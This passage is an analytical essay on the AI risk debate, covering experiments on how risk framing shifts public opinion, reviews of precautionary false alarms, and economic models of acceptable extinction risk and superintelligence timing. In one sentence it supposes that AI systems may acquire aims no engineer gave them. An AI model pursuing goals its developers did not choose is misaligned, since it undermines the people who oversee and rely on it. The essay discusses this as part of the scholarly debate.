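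The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They opposed drastic restrictions, which they thought would concentrate power, and wanted societies to get better at withstanding accidents and misuse. If Amodei is right that progress sped up in the summer of 2026, that counts against their forecast more than their advice, because stronger defences would help whoever is right.

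### What the disagreement is about

*Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 study, analysed guests' arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's popular long-form interview podcast. It used several language models to sort each argument's premises into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral values, and found little disagreement over values. On existential risk, guests mainly disagreed about causes, specifically whether designers can determine how a complex system behaves or whether it will develop behaviour that nobody chose. On jobs, they disagreed about whether the lessons of earlier technologies still apply.

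This describes Pinker and Amodei well. Both want people to flourish, but Pinker expects engineers to build machines that do as they are told, while Amodei thinks the machines may pick up aims that no engineer gave them. If that is the real disagreement, tests of how AI agents behave could narrow it, unlike charges of cowardice and greed. But the guests on one podcast don't represent everyone. Guillaume Verdon of effective accelerationism, for instance, doesn't mind whether future minds are biological, a view that no experiment on AI agents would change.

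## Does calling caution fear change people's minds?

No published experiment appears to test whether calling someone a "doomer" makes listeners trust that person less. Researchers have often tested a related question, whether good or bad news about a technology changes opinion. It does, usually by a little, and bad news increases support for regulation more than good news reduces it. When people have to choose between safety and innovation, they tend to choose safety. The growth-versus-fear framing has therefore probably persuaded few members of the public, but it may still persuade the much smaller group who write laws.

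### Lessons from nanotechnology

Nanotechnology suited this kind of research because most people had never heard of it and had no opinion to defend. The political scientist Michael Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, described it differently to different people in a national survey. According to NISE Net, a network of science museums, this was a 2004 telephone survey of 1,536 American adults, the same one that found readers of *Prey* unafraid. The descriptions had consistent but not large effects on opinion. Specific risks and benefits moved people more than general claims about the merits of science. This suggests that the growth-versus-fear framing may be a weak way to change minds, since it often makes very general claims, such as that progress is good, without describing the product.

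In December 2006 a team that included Dan Kahan of Yale Law School tested whether balanced information would bring people closer to agreement. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), about 1,500 people read a neutral definition of nanotechnology. Another 350 or so read the same definition, then a paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as breathing in harmful particles. Everyone then weighed the risks against the benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more benefit.

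The average score was 2.66 without the extra information and 2.65 with it, but people with different values moved in opposite directions. With the information, the average rose from 2.62 to 2.73 among individualists, who put a person's own claims before the group's, and fell from 2.70 to 2.54 among communitarians, who put the group's first. Kahan attributes this to "cultural cognition", the tendency to believe that conduct one admires is also safe. On this account, individualists discount the dangers of commerce because they admire it.

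These shifts are small. The gap between the two groups changed by 0.27 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for an effect in the predicted direction to count as significant. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), nevertheless described the evidence as "strong".

Among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Some promoters had concluded that knowledge reduces fear, but the people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease and private gun ownership. Learning about nanotechnology can't have reassured them about guns, so some other trait, such as individualism, probably explains both why they knew about nanotechnology and why they worried less.

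Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report a later experiment with 1,600 people in which participants thought nanotechnology riskier after hearing that it could deal with arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons. Their anxiety about those dangers apparently spread to the technology promoted as protection against them. Nobody has shown that this happens with AI. If it does, politicians who justify AI by warning of defeat by China may be making their own voters more nervous about AI.

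### Extinction warnings and present harms

Accelerationists are not the only people who accuse others of spreading fear. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The editors objected that talk of doomsday distracts from harm AI is already doing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for The New York Times.

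The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest study did not reproduce the drop.

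This is good evidence that a reader can worry about two things at once. It is weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, which have limited time and space and which Nature's editors were also complaining about. The participants were paid volunteers who answered straight after reading, so the experiments can't show what months of alarming coverage would do.

### Good news, bad news and regulation

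More detailed messages have larger effects. In an American experiment in May 2024, 829 people read a mock news article about AI's benefits, 877 read one of similar length about its risks, and 1,330 read neither. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article raised people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.40 points, and the risks article lowered them by 0.80. The risks article also made readers more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it, a view close to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

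The design may slightly exaggerate these effects. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in patience.

An earlier team had used a single sentence instead of an article, and it made little difference to support for developing AI. Support was 58% among people who read no such sentence, 59% among those who read a hopeful one and 55% among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A label like "decel" is much closer to a single sentence than to an article.

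Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave short texts about energy to 2,142 Americans. One text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. The other said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants rated how AI would affect the environment on a scale from −100 to 100. Readers of the hopeful text answered 20.5 points higher than the control group, and readers of the gloomy text answered 29.4 points lower.

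Those are big changes in belief, though people were partly repeating what they had just read. Their views on policy changed much less. On another scale of the same length, the gloomy text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points, and the hopeful text lowered it by 4.2. The drop was not significant at the usual 5% level, but the paper's abstract reports it without that qualification.

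*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most political of these experiments, conducted in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician who promised that AI and automation would bring new jobs and higher productivity. Others read a statement by one who warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, or by one who combined the two messages. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene. Among those who read no statement, 64% said yes.

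The three experiments asked about somewhat different policies, but the pattern is similar in all of them.

| Message | What people answered | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock news article | Importance of federal regulation, 1 to 7 | No significant change | Up 0.21 |
| Text about energy | Support for stricter environmental rules, −100 to 100 | Down 4.2, not significant | Up 5.4 |
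| Politician's statement | Share wanting politicians to intervene | Down 2.6 percentage points | Up 6.7 percentage points |

Someone who wants less regulation therefore gains little by praising AI and loses more if an opponent describes its dangers. That might be a reason to attack the opponent rather than praise AI, but none of these experiments included such an attack.

### Why AI had not divided voters

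Battiston and colleagues also asked why AI had not become a partisan issue, even though most people expected it to destroy jobs. They let participants choose among three Change.org petitions: one in favour of AI, one for protecting workers from it and one balanced. If political messages polarised people, each statement should have pushed readers towards the petition at the matching extreme.

Instead, the optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign anything, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. The statements mostly shifted the views of people who initially disagreed with them, so opinions moved closer together. Of those who signed a petition on the website, 52% chose the balanced one. The researchers conclude that politicians had little to gain from an extreme position on AI, especially while nobody knew who would benefit from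 AI and who would lose.

The effects on policy preferences didn't last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, it no longer made any difference which statement they had read.

This explanation was reasonable for politics in 2024, but it may not hold for 2026. An invented politician has no followers, whereas millions of people already trusted or distrusted President Trump when he called the danger a hoax. Voters who know little about a subject often adopt the position of the party they support. A single statement also can't reproduce the effect of hearing the same charge every week.

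Still, a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 found that views of AI's risks and benefits were mixed but not polarised. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a national panel from 2023 to 2025, similarly found that political ideology predicted opinions of climate scientists much better than opinions of AI scientists.

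The same study found that people thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences. A politician who calls careful AI scientists timid is therefore contradicting many listeners, who already think AI scientists are not careful enough.

### When people have to choose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between safety and innovation, whereas most polls let people ask for safety without giving anything up. In December 2025 the researchers showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, left the rules to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.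 Because a computer combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one contributed to a proposal's success.

People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals that aimed at innovation about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. People in China also leaned toward safety, but the difference was not statistically significant. People on the left and right hardly differed.

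This question is the closest thing to a public vote on growth against safety, and it is even built on the framing's premise that one has to come at the other's expense. The wording may have helped safety, though, because its full label, "people's safety against AI harms", mentioned people and harm, while the alternative was only "technological innovation in AI". The researchers tried to correct for this by describing concrete benefits and risks beforehand. A fairer test of the accelerationists' case might offer faster medical treatments or higher wages in place of "innovation". The gap was also 12 points, so many people still chose innovation.

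Ordinary polls give similar answers, but their sponsors often have a stake in the result. In a YouGov poll from the summer of 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and only 8% wanted to speed it up. In the spring of 2025, Gallup polled Americans for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt to keep America ahead of China. In that poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and only 9% wanted to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. The think tank might have preferred a different answer, so the agreement between the two polls is more persuasive than either poll alone.

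The choice of question still matters a great deal. In the same Gallup poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A campaigner could truthfully report either that four in five Americans want to put safety before speed or that four in five want to stay ahead. Mentioning data security in the question about rules also probably drew support from people who worry about identity theft but have no opinion on rogue AI.

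Even a poll without an obvious agenda can make the same people look hopeful or fearful, depending on which answer a newspaper prints. When YouGov surveyed Americans in March 2024, 31% expected AI to make their own lives easier and 13% expected it to make them harder. But 42% expected it to be bad for society, and only 27% expected it to be good.

### The missing experiment on "doomer"

None of this shows what happens when someone attacks the person who gives a warning. The closest evidence comes from a second part of the nanotechnology research. In the summer of 2007, Kahan's team wrote two short arguments, one for suspending nanotechnology until scientists knew more about its risks and one for continuing. They attributed the arguments to fictional experts whose values readers could recognise.

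Readers tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever that expert argued. When individualists saw an expert like themselves call for a pause and a different kind of expert call for progress, the usual division of opinion reversed. When both sides included experts of each kind, the division disappeared. According to Kahan and Rejeski, people lack the time and expertise to judge the science, so they trust those who share their outlook.

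A label could work in the same way. Hearing a speaker called a "doomer" could lead an individualist to see the speaker as an outsider before the speaker has said anything about AI, but it might make a communitarian trust the speaker more. An experiment that measured only the average effect could then find none, even though the label had affected nearly everyone.

The speaker's profession probably matters less. Brodeur and colleagues attributed half their texts to a scientist and half to a news report, and the attribution made almost no difference. *The hype effect*, an experiment with 622 Americans, used videos about AI that varied in how sensational they were, and this had limited direct effects on how credible viewers found the scientists. However, viewers who felt more anxious gave lower ratings to every kind of source. Anxiety wasn't randomly assigned, so frightening people may make them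 trust a speaker less, or anxious people may be more suspicious to begin with.

An experiment to settle the matter would be fairly simple. Everyone would read the same warning from the same AI researcher, and then one of five replies:

- a neutral paragraph on another subject;
- an argument that the danger is improbable;
- a remark that calls the researcher a doomer and gives no argument;
- the argument and the label together;
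- a remark that calls AI companies reckless and gives no argument.

Participants would then rate the researcher's credibility, estimate how likely the danger is and say which policies they support. The organisers would need to record participants' values and political party beforehand, vary the party of the person who replies, and repeat the questions a month later.

If calling caution fear lowered the target's credibility as much as the argument did, the label would be an effective substitute for argument. If it lowered only the credibility of the person using it, accelerationists should stop using it. The fifth reply would show whether calling opponents reckless works any better.

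The sample would have to be large. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. The required number rises with the square of the precision, so detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people, or nearly 1,600 per group and 8,000 in all, which is still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Comparing Republicans with Democrats would take even more people.

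### Why it could still work on officials

A framing that fails to persuade the public can still succeed with policymakers, because far fewer people need to be persuaded. Most polls would not detect the effect of a message that changes one mind in 50, but that message could change two votes in the Senate, where a single objection was enough to block Kennedy's shutdown bill.

Voters also put little pressure on officials to follow their preferences. In the petition experiment, about 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one on the website. Politicians may lose very little by ignoring the demand for AI rules, but they notice immediately when they annoy a rich donor.

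The people officials meet may also be unusual. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with good educations, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other respondents. Legislators, their advisers and the lobbyists who visit them come largely from this group, although the respondents themselves were not officials.

Only a few researchers have experimented on politicians themselves. Before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, while a comparison group received neither. About as many recipients followed the links in the stories as in the expert emails, even on such a technical subject. This suggests that a vivid account of growth under threat could get a legislator's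 attention without much evidence behind it. But following a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote differently, and a story about a victim of AI could work just as well.

Calling caution fear may give officials a respectable reason for what they had already decided, as it probably did for Republican leaders in September 2026. An experiment that measured only changes of mind would miss this effect.

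Finally, the framing could mislead officials about what voters want. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 and found that the politicians considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. A legislator who keeps hearing that only a few doomers want rules on AI might also misjudge the public, as Rip's nanotechnologists did when they imagined it was ready to panic. Researchers could test this by asking legislators how many of their constituents want stricter rules and then polling the same districts.

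## Is too much caution the costlier mistake?

People who call caution fear usually assume that too much of it does more harm than too much haste. They could be right even if they are wrong about why others urge caution, but the claim doesn't hold as a general rule. Governments have caused deaths through caution, most clearly by closing nuclear reactors. But most of the regulations that opponents of caution list as false alarms dealt with hazards that were real or are still in dispute. For AI, economic models can justify anything from stopping immediately to accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, depending on assumptions about wealth, long life and future generations.

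### Four false alarms out of 88

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's review of regulations that critics had called needless. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts and found 88 such cases. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist.

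| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| No government acted | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

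This is embarrassing for people who compile lists of failed warnings, because most of the cases came from a few of their books. Aaron Wildavsky, who advocated trial and error, had supplied the cases of acid rain and global warming.

But the review can't show how often regulators make mistakes, because Hansen and Tickner started from critics' complaints rather than a random sample of regulations. Their criteria also make false alarms hard to find. Counting only the 28 cases they classed as real risks and the four they classed as false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. And a rule against a real risk can still cost more than it saves. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as real because it had damaged certain sensitive forests, although most forests were not known to have suffered. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2007 that their criteria could label even an unproven risk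 "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is stronger than a count like this can support.

A false alarm also does not mean that the decision to act on it was bad. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, appeared among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. President Ford said he would "gamble on the side of caution" and asked Congress to pay for vaccinating the whole country. The epidemic never came. When officials stopped the programme, about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, including six deaths.

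The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million, while the flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Ford's advisers had good reason to think the chance was higher. A fairer criticism is that they barely discussed the cheaper precaution of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared.

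Two of the four false alarms, the flu programme and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight, did not restrict a technology. The other two were warning labels on saccharin and a long reluctance to approve irradiated food.

### The price of closing reactors

Economists have found much larger losses from caution in nuclear power. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan stopped its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. In a later brief, Neidell and colleagues put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Their estimate of deaths from higher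 prices exceeded that toll within four years only when they extrapolated it to the whole of Japan.

The finding about winter deaths matters more than the comparison with the accident. The accident had already happened, so stopping the other reactors could not save anyone from it. The government needed to compare the winter deaths with the number a second accident might cause, multiplied by the chance of one. Evacuation is also a precaution, so if officials moved too many people, the case against caution is stronger than the comparison suggests. The abstract of the revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the winter deaths but omits the comparison with the accident.

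Germany responded to Fukushima by closing almost half its reactors immediately and planning to close the rest by 2022. Power companies replaced the lost electricity mainly with coal power and imports. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The economics blog Marginal Revolution publicised their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their cost estimate to €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but still concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of an accident could think the closures worthwhile.

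A rough calculation supports them. If a serious accident in Germany would cost €200 billion, then even on the lowest estimate of their cost, the closures break even only if they reduce the yearly chance of such an accident by at least 1.5 percentage points. By 2011, two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had occurred in roughly 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors together had about a 0.2% chance of one each year.

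This is good evidence that caution can cause deaths, and Hansen and Tickner's method could not have detected them. They did not count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because American utilities had begun to delay and cancel reactors for financial reasons before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the calculation is possible only because engineers had run reactors for decades and doctors knew how coal smoke harms people, and nobody has a comparable accident rate for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

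### Golden Rice

The dispute over Golden Rice, which critics of precaution often cite, is harder to settle. Scientists modified the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021.

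In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade of delay in introducing golden rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. That estimate depends on when the rice would have been ready and how many people would have eaten it. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and researchers did not announce a far richer one until 2005. In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued that activists were not mainly to blame for the delay, noting that the rice had yielded less than ordinary varieties in trials.

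Opponents of Golden Rice destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, and in 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permits for growing it after activists sued. Caution therefore caused some of the delay, and children probably suffered as a result. But breeders also needed time to make the rice work, so critics are wrong to blame fear for the whole delay.

### Why a list of failed warnings proves little

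Some warnings on the usual lists came true. The blogger algon33 notes that machines put textile workers out of work and that coffee shops helped bring about revolutions. The blogger thinks the benefits of most such changes outweighed the losses, and most people would agree about looms. Those benefits are a reason to accept the harm, but the people who predicted it were still right.

Other warnings look false because people acted on them. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Seven years later, one of the books in Hansen and Tickner's search dismissed the danger. Anyone who judges warnings by how much harm followed will count those that prevented the most harm as failures.

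Survivorship bias, the error of studying only what lasted, also affects these lists. People who make them tend to choose technologies everybody now uses, such as trains and electric light. They seldom mention leaded petrol, which public-health scientists warned about in the 1920s, because nobody sells it for ordinary cars any more.

Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to add the correct warning to the list. Suppose a historian thinks a technology is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 0.1% chance of extinction. If everyone survives, the historian should lower the probability that the risk was 10% only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely either way, at 90% or 99.9%. Some philosophers would reject even this small change, because no historian could have observed extinction. This does not make warnings of extinction true, and people who predict it by a date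 that passes uneventfully should lose credibility like any other forecasters.

Caution over recombinant DNA is easier to judge than caution in most other cases. No known epidemic has come from the technology, which could mean that the hazard was low, that containment worked, or both. But the American authorities moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of containment in 1980, and researchers have since done enormous numbers of them in ordinary laboratories. If a million experiments produce no outbreak, the chance that any one experiment causes an outbreak is unlikely to be above three in a million, because at that rate there would be a 95% chance of having seen at least one. The hazard of routine work was therefore low, and the strictest early rules for it probably prevented very little. The same reasoning doesn't apply to experiments on dangerous germs, which researchers still do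 under strict containment.

### Jones's bargain

For a hazard that might happen only once, economists use models instead of track records. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, say 10% a year, but carries a chance δ of killing everyone in each year that it runs. Society chooses how long to run it. If people survive, they keep the higher standard of living for ever. They should stop when consumption reaches the level c* at which

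v(c*) = g / δ

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. If δ is 1%, running the AI for another year costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% of 6) and gains 10%. Society should therefore continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

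How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. When γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and when γ is 3, an eighth.

With γ at 1, v rises by one each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7, so for v to rise by the required four, consumption must grow about 55-fold. This takes 40 years at 10% annual growth. If δ, the annual risk of extinction, is 1%, humanity's chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Under the model, the best choice is therefore to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If δ is 2% instead, the expected loss in the first year is 12% and the gain only 10%, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

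With γ at 2 and δ at 1%, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. So v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today's. Society should stop at that point, after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% chance.

The equation also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor ones. With γ at 2, v is 2.5 for someone with half the average American consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average. If the AI carries a 1% risk each year, the poorer person should want to run it and the richer person should want it shut off at once. Technology investors who follow their own interests may still want to run it, since they would get much more than an average share of the growth.

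### Longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones assumes that society faces the danger once, when it adopts the AI, instead of every year, and asks how high a chance of extinction would be worth accepting. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and another that makes consumption infinite.

| What a successful AI delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
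|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra consumption soon adds almost nothing to people's lives. Longer life justifies a far larger risk. In the model, an additional year of life doesn't lose value the way an additional dollar does, so people are accepting one risk of death to reduce another. The accelerationists' claim that delay costs lives is therefore a better argument for taking risks than their promise of abundance.

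Caring more about the future can lower the acceptable risk or raise it greatly. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but rises to 91% if it halves the death rate. Jones counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and in his model longer lives also make the population permanently larger or faster-growing.

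*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the choice depends on γ. In its models, the planner tolerates very little risk of extinction when γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow, but tolerates much more when γ is 1 or less.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would favour caution. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, which is the main argument for a pause. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include it, and results from code corrected in August 2025 support a pause in some cases.

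### When speed could make us safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk for a while. They consider dangers that last as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, as the danger of nuclear war might, so staying at that level longer adds risk. For example, if a stage of development lasts 100 years and carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the world has about a 90% chance of surviving it. Doubling the speed of progress would shorten the stage to 50 years and raise the chance of survival to about 95%.

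If no later stage is ever safe enough, a catastrophe will eventually happen, so in this model speed can't make things worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to hope later stages will be safer. As people get richer, they lose less by giving up consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible government spends more on safety. Risk then rises before it falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of this trade-off as accepting more risk each year in return for fewer years of risk.

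The result depends on progress speeding up everywhere at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the yearly danger equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls to 1/(1 + t)² after t years, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the yearly dangers add up to 2 over all time, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. Building more powerful AI while research on controlling it continues at its old pace looks much more like this counterexample than like progress everywhere. Vitalik Buterin's plan to speed up defensive technologies first fits the model better than e/acc does.

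Danger may also come from the act of invention. If each new experiment carries its own fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If doing many at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth raises this kind of risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), quotes their passage on the dangers of experimenting faster, yet calls executives' habit of slowing down in uncertain times "structurally misguided". Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does not support that claim about executives.

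Their model also depends on a competent government. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that the 2020 version treats policy as one choice made by the whole world to maximise its welfare, according to a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Rival countries and companies don't choose that way. A firm that takes a risk keeps much of the profit, while everyone shares the danger. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that the 2020 version linked danger to consumption, when technology is the more likely source, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. The newer version links danger to technology, which addresses this objection but not Shulman's.

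In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Such a machine might kill everyone, but it might also protect people from engineered diseases and other dangers. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI accounts for most of it and to raise it if the other dangers are larger, but we can't determine from the models which is the case.

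### Nick Bostrom's two answers

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of other galaxies by more than 10 million years. If humanity could settle them, every second of delay would forgo a vast number of future lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste less than 1% of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. His conclusion holds only if people who might never exist count as much as those alive now. He said in the same paper that concern for existing people would favour more speed.

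He worked out that second view more than two decades later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep their death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy whenever

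(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever that chance is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the threshold falls to about 44%. Bostrom also admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, though the toss wouldn't change their expected years of life.

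A second invented example shows how much the case for waiting depends on whose lives count. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety research would lower that by one percentage point. About 2.5% of people alive today would die during a year's wait. That risk lowers each person's chance of reaching the long life by about two points, while the research raises it by only one, so people alive today should want to launch now. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and who sees a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, loses less than a tenth of a point by waiting and gains one. That person should wait, even if both sides agree on every fact about AI and neither is afraid.

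In Bostrom's fuller models, it is usually worth waiting a few months or years, and longer if the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to test. He therefore often favours hurrying until the system exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent". The label fits the first stage of the plan better than the second. Bostrom says in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the analysis of how to minimise existential risk, and that anyone choosing a date would need to consider other factors too.

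He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might pause too early and lose the will to pause again, exempt military projects, or build a system of control that outlasts the danger. But his own plan also depends on a pause, which would come when the finished machine is most valuable to its owners and a rival may be only months behind.
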